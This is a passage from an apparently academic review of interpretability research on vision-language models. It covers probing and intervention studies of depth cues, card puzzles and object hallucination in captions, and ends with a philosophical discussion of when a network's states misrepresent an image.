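When $u$ was one standard deviation larger, $M$ was only 0.12 larger in layers 12–23 but 0.88 larger in layers 24–35, the last third of the model. Two other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, also showed a strong link between $u$ and $M$ only in the later layers. Some of this rise is unavoidable, because the state at the last position in the last layer determines the answer, so a probe there measures nearly the same thing as the output.

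An interchange intervention, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gives firmer evidence. They copied the state at the last position from the run on the edited image into the run on the ordinary image, one layer at a time. Copying it in layers 4–10 had almost no effect. Copying it at the start of layer 27 moved $t$ by 0.067, and copying it after that layer's attention step moved $t$ by 0.227. Copying it at the output moved $t$ by 0.301, the maximum possible, because the copied state then produces the edited image's own answer. Adding a third leg therefore multiplied the odds of "three" against "two" by only about 1.35 on average, and three quarters of the change in $t$ was present after layer 27's attention step.

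The weak effect of earlier copies is harder to interpret because the visual tokens still came from the ordinary ostrich. Later attention steps could have read two legs from them again and overwritten what the researchers had copied.

Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found a boundary at nearly the same depth in the same model. The model had to choose cards from a grid so that the selection fitted a budget and several other rules. They altered one card outside the solution to look tempting, and kept 99 four-card grids that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had solved before the change but not after. They then copied the states at all prompt positions from the original run into the altered one. This restored a valid answer in 96% of cases at the first layer, 88% at layer 24 and 3% at layer 27. States from an unrelated grid restored almost no valid answers.

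The early success is expected, since replacing every state at the first layer amounts to showing the model the original picture. The later collapse, after layer 24, seems to depend on which states were replaced. An answer here lists several items, and the intervention changed the states at the prompt but not at the answer's words. By layer 27, the information needed for those words had apparently already been transferred from the prompt, so correcting the prompt's states came too late. (Zhou and colleagues could still change the answer in the last layers because their model produced a single number directly from the last prompt position.) The cut-off varies between models. It came at about 60% of the depth in Gemma-3-4B, while the intervention still helped at 85% in InternVL3-8B.

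### Cues that usually work

Late arrival doesn't explain why models so often judge the lower of two objects in an image to be closer when it isn't. Zou and Marttinen (2026) studied this mistake in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* by asking models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In their photographs, when two objects were at clearly different heights in the frame, the lower one was closer 76.3% of the time, so height is a useful cue. They then rendered scenes in which the lower object was farther away. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 94.4% in scenes where height and size both agreed with depth, but 42.8% in scenes where height was misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4%, so it followed the misleading cue almost every time.

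A linear probe did far better. For objects A and B, the researchers averaged the visual tokens over each object to get $c_A$ and $c_B$, and trained the probe on the difference $d = c_A - c_B$, using scenes where neither height nor size indicated depth. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was correct in 99.0% of the scenes with misleading heights. On photographs with misleading heights, it was correct 82.6% of the time. This fell to 40.3% when a grey image replaced the photograph, so the probe was not simply relying on which objects are usually in front, such as cups in front of sofas.

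To test whether this information could change the answer, they took the probe's direction $v$ and calculated $z = v \cdot d$, which is positive if A reads as closer. They then shifted the tokens over the two objects in opposite directions:

$$h_A \leftarrow h_A + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v, \qquad h_B \leftarrow h_B - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength relative to the typical length of a token at that layer. The table shows percentage accuracy when height was misleading.

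| Model | Rendered, before | Rendered, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 61.8 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 | 32.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 | 57.0 | 52.8 | 47.2 |

In the first two models, depth information can clearly influence the answer, and strengthening it partly overcomes the cue. In the other two, strengthening it helped only slightly in rendered scenes and had no effect or a harmful one in photographs. How well depth could be decoded did not predict this difference between models. In Gemma-4-12B, depth was almost perfectly readable after the first layer, yet strengthening it raised accuracy in rendered scenes only from 34.0% to 37.6%.

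Even when the edit succeeds, it may have supplied a comparison that the model had not made, because it writes the probe's prediction of which object is closer, $\mathrm{sign}(z)$, into the model. *CueClash* applied the same idea to two Qwen3-VL models by swapping the depths of two objects in the visual tokens. At layer 12, a swap at four times the natural size changed 7–9% of the answers, compared with 2–3% for a random edit. By layer 20, the effect was gone.

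Zhou and colleagues also used the models' answers to look for unused detail, blurring the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps until no outlines remained. Depending on the model, 29–48% of answers never changed. On RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the unchanged answers were still 93.3% correct. Since an unchanged answer keeps its original mark, the 93.3% only means that these answers had been about as accurate as the others from the start. The researchers treat the share of unchanged answers as a conservative estimate of insensitivity to detail, but it could easily be too high. A model that says "no" whenever it can't make anything out would keep all its original "no" answers, including those that had depended on detail in the sharp image.

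### Content that gets left behind

Zou and Marttinen's probes at the last position of the prompt seem to show that depth information disappears before the output. In rendered scenes, linear probes there were generally near chance at identifying the closer object, but they predicted the letter of the correct option with up to 91.3% accuracy in Qwen and 85.3% in LLaVA-OneVision. On photographs, accuracy for the letter peaked at 75.3% in Qwen and 67.2% in LLaVA-OneVision.

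But the closer object may still be present in these states. The letter A means the mug if the options are "A: mug, B: sofa", and the sofa if they are swapped. To recover the object, a probe has to combine the letter with the order of the options, which a weighted sum cannot do if both orders are equally common. The model has probably translated "the mug" into the letter that its answer requires. The letter result also needs a comparison with the model's own answers on the same scenes, because a probe can read the right letter wherever the model is about to write it. The result would be evidence of a gap only if the probe were more accurate than the model.

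Some content is missing because the question calls for only a short answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared the hidden states with the scores the model uses to pick its next word. When they asked whether an image contained a blue sphere, the two highest scores, for "Yes" and "No", mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how noisy the image was. Probes given more of the top scores could also read the sphere's size and material. This information had reached the output scores, but the model left it out of the answer because the question was only about whether the sphere was present.

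Content can also remain readable in a place where it no longer has any effect. In Yoshida and colleagues' tests with diagrams, probe accuracy at the visual tokens hardly changed across the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B's language model. The researchers then replaced the most readable tokens with an average state and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of random tokens. Replacing the readable tokens lowered the model's accuracy on node shape by 52 points more than replacing random ones at the language model's input, by 10 points more at layer 18, and by no more at layer 35. The shape was still readable at layer 35, but any shape information used in the answer had already passed to the text tokens. A probe that succeeds only on late visual tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to use something it had available.

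The same experiment could not settle whether the model uses the information in the cases that first suggested a gap. Qwen3-VL-8B was right about the direction of an arrow 53.9% of the time and about whether a path connected two nodes 55.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On flowcharts, both scores were exactly 50%. Removing information cannot lower scores this close to chance by much. The readouts for arrows were also modest. The study gives good evidence that the model uses information about colours and shapes, which it mostly gets right, but does not explain why it fails on arrows.

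### Facts that the model cannot combine

Sometimes a model has every fact it needs but fails to combine them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 of Dai and colleagues' cards correctly when shown them one at a time, but chose a valid set from a grid of eight only 5.75% of the time. To rule out that the full grid was harder to read, the researchers kept the 362 grids for which the model answered every question about the individual cards correctly when shown the whole grid. It found a valid set in 5.8% of those.

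Finding the right cards was not the main obstacle either. When the prompt described the target cards and asked only for their names, four models returned the right set from eight-card grids 66–98% of the time. Replacing the picture with text helped most models a little. Gemma-3-27B rose from 19.75% to 33.5%, so most of its failures had little to do with vision.

Probes on the last prompt position could partly identify which cards belonged to the solution, with an AUC of 0.69–0.73. The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random card from the solution above a random one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. This is weak evidence that the model held the solution, because a state that registered only which cards were cheap and had the required colour might produce a similar score.

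*CueClash* includes a useful check for this kind of failure. It gave the two Qwen3-VL models the exact positions of the objects as text, with no image, and they judged only 53–56% of statements about the scenes correctly. These models therefore could not have made much use of any layout information in their visual tokens. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 99–100% when they received the positions along with a definition of each relation, so their mistakes came from an earlier step, getting the layout from the picture.

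### How much of the gap does the probe create?

A linear probe in *CueClash* read each object's depth from Qwen3-VL-4B's visual tokens with an $R^2$ of 0.86 at the language model's input, accounting for 86% of the variation in depth, and 0.93 at layer 16. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the $R^2$ was 0.61 at the input and 0.89 at layer 28. But a similar probe that received only exact measurements of the flat picture, such as where each object touches the ground, reached 0.87, and a more flexible one reached 0.95. The model's states contain what the picture contains in a convenient form, and the probe may have learned by itself how to turn this into depth.

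The same comparison almost eliminates one apparent case of hidden knowledge. On statements for which the flat picture was misleading, leaving out the question of which object was closer, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 51.0% correctly. A probe at the answer position recovered the truth for 65.8%, and a reader with nothing but picture measurements for 65.2%. The gap of 14.8 points then splits into two parts:

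$$65.8 - 51.0 = (65.8 - 65.2) + (65.2 - 51.0) = 0.6 + 14.2$$

Only the 0.6 points are evidence that the model had computed more than a trained reader could get from the picture. In both studies, the researchers also gave the depth probes information that the models did not have, namely which tokens covered each object.

Researchers have made similar claims about text-only models. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected a model's errors from its hidden states better than existing methods did. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's own text did. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then scored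 new answers along that direction. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method reached 80% accuracy on four-option science questions, compared with 48% for choosing the answer whose text the model assigned the highest probability.

However, the probability a model assigns to an answer's text may be a poor measure of what it would output. A model that ranks the answer texts badly might still pick the right letter from a lettered list of options. In that case, the model could output the content found by the readout when prompted differently.

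The readout's largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but their size depended on which questions the direction came from. In three small models, the readout raised accuracy by 38–45 points with a direction from TruthfulQA's own questions, but by only 5–13 points with one from the science questions. The TruthfulQA direction may reflect what that benchmark's correct answers look like.

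*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve error detection beyond everything that can be learned from the output. Adding them raised the AUC by 0.002–0.004 on one task and by 0.03–0.06 on multiple-choice questions, a real but small gain.

These text-only studies cannot settle how to interpret the findings on vision-language models. Zou and Marttinen had already asked for a letter, and the wording of the question is unlikely to explain a difference between 42.8% and 99.0%. Still, theirs is the only study here with such a wide gap, and also the one in which an edit based on the probe changed many answers. Easier cues seem the best explanation for their result. For the edited ostriches, the cause is probably a combination of habit and late arrival. For *CueClash*'s small models and the card puzzles, a missing skill and computation done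 by the probe itself explain most of the results, and a loss of content on the way to the output has the least support as a cause of errors.

### Leaving something out of a caption

All the image-and-text experiments above used questions, which can be answered incorrectly, but a response to "Describe the image" can omit details without being wrong. If a network writes "an ostrich in a field" for the three-legged bird, the caption contains nothing false, even if a probe can read the third leg from the network's hidden states. Training encourages such omissions because the loss rewards matching captions written by people, who leave out most of what they see. A probe will nearly always find more in the hidden states than a caption mentions, so the difference doesn't measure failure.

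The findings on timing should apply to captioning, because image content also has to reach the words of a caption before the last layers. The preference for easy cues should apply too, at least where a caption states a relation such as "in front of". Results from card puzzles and from readouts that choose among ready-made answers are less informative about captions. When Armstrong and colleagues used their readout to pick the best of five answers a model had written to open questions, accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the model's 36.0% without it.

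Asking about a missing detail after the caption can show whether the network only omitted it or failed to use it. Suppose the image shows an ostrich with three legs, and the caption doesn't mention them. If the network answers "three" to "How many legs does the ostrich have?", it could use the information but left it out of the caption. If it answers "two" while a well-controlled probe decodes three, the network failed to report information that can be read from the layer. Researchers can also have the network continue a caption that forces a choice, such as "an ostrich standing on its", and compare the probabilities of "two" and "three". Captions that contradict the image are better evidence of a failure than captions that omit the detail, so a study should count captions with "two legs" separately from those that don't mention legs.

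## What do the inner states contain when a caption names something that is not there?

Captioners sometimes name things that are missing from the picture. These errors matter for more than reliability, because to say that a captioner's states represent benches, we need to be able to say that they are sometimes wrong about benches. A state that could never be wrong would only vary along with the world, as tree rings vary with a tree's age. If a dry year leaves no ring, the tree hasn't made a mistake, although someone who counts its rings may.

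A caption that mentions an absent bench does not by itself show that the network's visual tokens misrepresent the photograph in Harding's sense. The network may write "bench" after "a park with a" because the word often follows that phrase in its training captions, even when nothing in the visual tokens is bench-like.

### Counting absent objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced the standard measure of object hallucination, CHAIR. It has two versions:

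$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One photograph shows a woman on the phone and no bench. One captioner produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". This caption mentions three objects, one of them absent, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3 and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. Another captioner mentioned only the woman and the phone. Over both captions, $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/5 and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1/2. The older CIDEr score was higher for the caption with the bench, at 0.87 against 0.54.

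CHAIR covers only the 80 MSCOCO categories and their synonyms. An object counts as present if it appears in either the image's labels or the human captions. Both are necessary because people leave out much of what they see when they write captions, and the labels miss some objects that people name. For example, the only tables labelled are dining tables, but people also call a coffee table a "table".

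The recurrent captioners of 2018 hallucinated an object in 7.4–17.7% of their captions. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 49.8% for the smaller LLaVA 1.5 and 31.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B. These newer models wrote descriptions several sentences long, with many more chances to go wrong, so the higher rates don't mean that captioners have become worse.

Rohrbach and colleagues also compared the errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one that received only the image and one that received only the preceding words. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the word model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", while the image model's top predictions did not include it. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors of this kind. This suggests that the errors come from learned word patterns, but the comparison did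 not examine the captioners' internal states, which might still represent a fork.

### Confidence in real and absent objects

Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, looked inside two models, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with 7 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens to every visual token at every layer and recorded the highest probability that any of them gave to an object's name:

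$$c_o = \max_{i,\,l}\; p(o \mid h_i^l)$$

They call this the model's internal confidence in object $o$. In LLaVA, it is the highest of more than 18,000 probabilities, so it is high whenever the probability is high for even one patch at one layer.

Across 5,000 photographs, confidence was higher for objects that were present than for objects that were absent. This comparison is easier than separating real from hallucinated objects within the model's own captions, because the model would never have mentioned most absent objects. On the captions, confidence had an AUC of 0.83 for InstructBLIP and 0.68 for LLaVA, where guessing gives 0.5. The probability the models assigned to the word when writing it was almost useless for this, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.47.

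The visual tokens often represent a hallucinated object more weakly than a real one. But LLaVA's AUC of 0.68 means that the hallucinated object scores higher in about a third of comparisons with a real one. The lens causes some of these reversals. Jiang and colleagues suspect that people score low on "person" because their patches decode to more specific words such as "skier" or "girl".

### Removing an object's direction

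Jiang and colleagues then tried to delete hallucinated objects from the visual tokens. They ran the object's name through the language model as text and took the hidden state $t$ at its last token. From each visual token $h$ that pointed at all in the same direction, they subtracted a multiple of $t$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } h\cdot t > 0$$

If $h = (2, 1)$ and $t = (1, 0)$, then $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 1)$, which removes the direction exactly. Jiang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1.5$ for InstructBLIP and $\alpha = 3.5$ for LLaVA. The LLaVA value gives $(-5, 1)$, so the edited states pointed away from the word 2.5 times as strongly as the original states had pointed towards it.

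The table shows results for 5,000 photographs, using the human labels to decide which objects to delete. The last row comes from a separate run aimed at deleting the correct objects instead.

| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects before the edit | 4,545 | 4,372 |
| Hallucinated objects after the edit | 2,672 | 3,348 |
| Correct objects before the edit | 14,178 | 15,053 |
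| Correct objects after the edit | 14,189 | 15,061 |
| Targeted hallucinations that disappeared | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Correct objects that disappeared when targeted | 15.0% | 8.3% |

The edit hardly changed the total number of correct objects, partly because Jiang and colleagues chose their settings from those that had not reduced correct objects in a trial on 500 photographs. Most settings for InstructBLIP failed that requirement, and very large values of $\alpha$ made the captions nonsensical.

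In LLaVA, 72.8% of the targeted hallucinations disappeared, but the total fell by only 23%. If the 72.8% applies to all 4,372 hallucinated objects in the original captions, about 1,190 of them survived, and the other 2,160 or so in the new captions were new. Deleting an absent object apparently often led LLaVA to mention a different one.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which objects are hallucinated, so Jiang and colleagues also deleted every object whose internal confidence fell below a threshold, 0.2 for InstructBLIP and 0.1 for LLaVA. On 500 new photographs, the number of hallucinated objects fell by about a quarter in each model, from 564 to 419 for InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 for LLaVA. On two newer models, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 23.8% to 17.2% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% for Cambrian-1, while the share of real objects mentioned did not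 change.

Jiang and colleagues infer from the difference between the last two rows of the table that hallucinated objects are more weakly present in the visual tokens and so easier to remove. Another explanation is that hallucinated details are fragile, and many other disturbances would also change them. As a partial control, editing out correct objects slightly raised the number of hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions, to 4,583, so editing does not reduce hallucination in general. A fuller control would subtract the direction of an unrelated object and count how many of the original hallucinations remain.

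### Where the absent object comes from

Later work suggests that hallucinations have several sources. *Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence scores of real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA 1.5 overlap noticeably at the visual tokens. In one skiing photograph with no bag in it, the visual tokens supported the word "bag", while the states at the prompt's words gave it little probability. Across several models, the same score separated real from hallucinated objects better at the prompt's words than at the visual tokens, with an AUC at least 8 points higher. The prompt's states can draw on the whole image, which may explain why one misleading patch affects them less.

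Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA attended to the image about as strongly when it wrote hallucinated objects as when it wrote real ones. So they decoded the three visual tokens that received the most attention, and flagged an object as hallucinated if none of the top decoded words resembled its name. This method detected about 80% of the hallucinated objects, and about 79% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated. On the same test, Jiang and colleagues' confidence score detected 69% with a precision of 67%.

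Most of the 20% that escaped presumably did so because a visual token decoded to the absent object, as one would expect if the visual tokens misrepresent the image. In the other 80%, the visual tokens may still have represented the object, because Wang and colleagues used only the top word and "bowl" might have come second.

Wang and colleagues next masked the attended regions in the photograph and had LLaVA describe it again. In about two thirds of cases, the hallucinated object disappeared. Typical examples were a round, ceramic-looking area that had led to "bowl" and a dark, blurry rectangle that had led to "cell phone". In the other third, the object persisted, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none, and attention moved to other regions. Wang and colleagues attribute these persistent cases to the language model's expectations. Showing that a particular region caused a hallucination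 that disappeared would also require masking other regions of the same size, since a new description can omit an uncertain detail for many reasons.

The bowl suggests a third possibility besides a false object in the visual tokens and a pure language habit. The visual tokens may correctly contain "round" and "ceramic", but the language model may then turn these properties into the wrong noun, much as LLaVA called a zebra a striped giraffe when its training captions left out zebras. The error would then first appear in the states at the text positions.

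Other evidence for false content in the visual tokens is weaker. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe detected a bench in LLaVA's visual tokens for a photograph of a skateboarder with no bench in it, and that LLaVA's description then mentioned two benches. But this is one photograph, and the probe was trained on labels for what LLaVA's descriptions mentioned, not what the photographs showed, so it may have learned to recognise scenes in which LLaVA tends to mention benches.

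*PAS* (2025) reports that when models hallucinate, they often depend heavily on the words they have already generated. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, argue that visual processing also goes wrong. They asked five models whether an object was present, added noise to the visual tokens, and then restored the output of one component at a time from a run without the noise. The components that supported the right answer when a model was correct pushed towards the wrong answer when it hallucinated. This result is partly built into the test, because in the hallucination cases the restored outputs came from a run that had ended in the wrong answer.

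They also found other components that contributed more when a model hallucinated. Weakening these reduced false "yes" answers by 40–76%, while accuracy fell by at most two points. Fewer false "yes" answers should raise accuracy, so where accuracy did not rise, the model must have lost a similar number of correct "yes" answers.

A model's hidden states sometimes mark an object as doubtful even when the model confirms, if asked, that the object is there. *CLOSE* (2026) scored each mentioned object with a linear function of the hidden state at the first token of its name, which worked best about halfway through the layers. Of the hallucinated objects that the models confirmed when asked, 68–82% were among the riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with 17–29% of the confirmed real objects. The score is useful for catching errors, but a high-risk score for "bench" may reflect only weak support from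 the image, rather than information that there is no bench. *TruthLens* (2026) found that hidden states separate real from hallucinated objects much less well when a model is bad at the task, as LLaVA 1.5 is on CLEVR's artificial scenes.

### Correcting a state

Harding's test for misrepresentation is an intervention called "correct". It changes a state $h$ into $a(h)$ so that probes for the property move closer to the truth:

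$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\bigr) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p \,\|\, g(h)\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the true answer, $g$ is a probe's prediction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction is from the truth. Suppose a photograph has no bench, but a probe on the visual tokens gives an 80% probability that there is one. The distance is then $-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.3$ bits. If the edit lowers the probability to 10%, the distance falls to $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits.

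The inequality must hold for every successful probe that reads the state in a way the rest of the network plausibly could. As in the test for Use, probes for everything else must give almost the same predictions as before. If the state misrepresented the photograph, the caption should then lose the word "bench" and otherwise stay the same.

Copying the visual tokens from another photograph without a bench would not be enough. Harding points out that this swap assumes the network represents the other photograph correctly, which is part of what we want to find out.

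None of the experiments described here fully meets these conditions on captions. Jiang and colleagues come closest, because they edited the states toward what the image showed and the captions improved. But they did not use probes to check whether the states still represented the rest of the scene, and in LLaVA their edit went well past removing the object's direction. Their practical version also deleted the objects with the lowest internal confidence, which the visual tokens seemed to contain least, so its success is hard to interpret as correcting a false state. The edit may instead have given the language model strong evidence against a word it was about to generate from learned language patterns.

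A proper test could use the same tools. Researchers would collect captions that mention an absent object and group them by whether probes trained on human labels detect that object in the visual tokens. They would then edit the states only until the probes classify the object as absent. If the visual tokens misrepresent the image, this small edit should remove the object's name from captions where the probes had detected it, but have little effect on the others.

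### What makes a state about benches?

Even if the test succeeds, whether the edited state represented a bench depends on what gives a state its content, and philosophers disagree about that.

On a purely informational account, a state represents whatever it reliably varies with. This makes error hard to explain, as it was for the brain area that responds to both faces and outlets that look like faces.

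Functional accounts avoid the problem by judging a state by what training selected it for. For captioners, however, this function is ambiguous because the training loss rewards matching the words that people wrote. If people who describe kitchens often mention a microwave, a state that makes "microwave" more likely for every kitchen lowers the loss. Its function might be to track microwaves or to predict what a person would write, and it misrepresents a kitchen without a microwave only if its function is to track them. Harding avoids this ambiguity by having the researcher specify the task, but notes that current models are trained in several stages with different objectives.

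In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a functional account of how a language model's vectors, which the network handles only as numbers, can refer to things in the world without borrowing their meaning from human readers. They call this referential grounding. Roughly, a state has it if training selected the state because it responds to some condition in the world, and if the state influences the output.

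They describe two ways this can happen. Fine-tuning on people's preferences can reward a model for being factually right, which is a standard outside language. In limited domains, training on text alone may also favour states that track the world, because such states help predict the text. They don't claim that models understand anything.

They also argue that processing images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A captioner's visual tokens come straight from a photograph, but this doesn't determine the function of its states. On their view, training that penalises a captioner for naming absent objects would do more to determine whether its "microwave" state is about microwaves. Their account also allows a hallucinated "microwave" to be meaningful and false, provided that the states behind the word acquired their function from cases where they tracked real microwaves.

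A third family of accounts explains representation by structure. A map represents a city because the relations among its marks match the relations among the streets, and it misrepresents a street whose mark is in the wrong place. These accounts suit some findings about captioners, such as visual tokens that preserve the order of coloured squares. They fit a caption that names an absent bench less well, because it is unclear what in the network would correspond to the misplaced mark. A correspondence is also easy to find if any mapping is allowed, as the proof about unrestricted maps in causal abstraction showed, so a structural account also needs evidence that the network uses the structure.

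A sceptic can reply that talk of misrepresentation is unnecessary. If a probe can decode "bench" from the visual tokens, and editing those tokens removes "bench" from the caption, then we know a correlation and a causal effect, and saying that LLaVA misrepresents the photograph adds nothing. Harding leaves room for a related view, an error theory, on which we can explain networks by their vectors or their inputs and outputs, but not by what their states represent.

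The sceptic is right that the "correct" intervention measures only correlations and effects, with human labels as the standard of truth. But if the inner state misrepresents the image, correcting it should help with more than one task, as with Yetman's map. The edit should therefore also improve the answers to "Is there a bench?" and "Is there anywhere to sit?", which the correlation and the single effect alone do not predict. If the edit removes one word from one kind of caption and changes nothing else, the sceptic's description is enough. Jiang and colleagues measured their object edits only on captions, so a simple next step would be to ask the edited models these questions.
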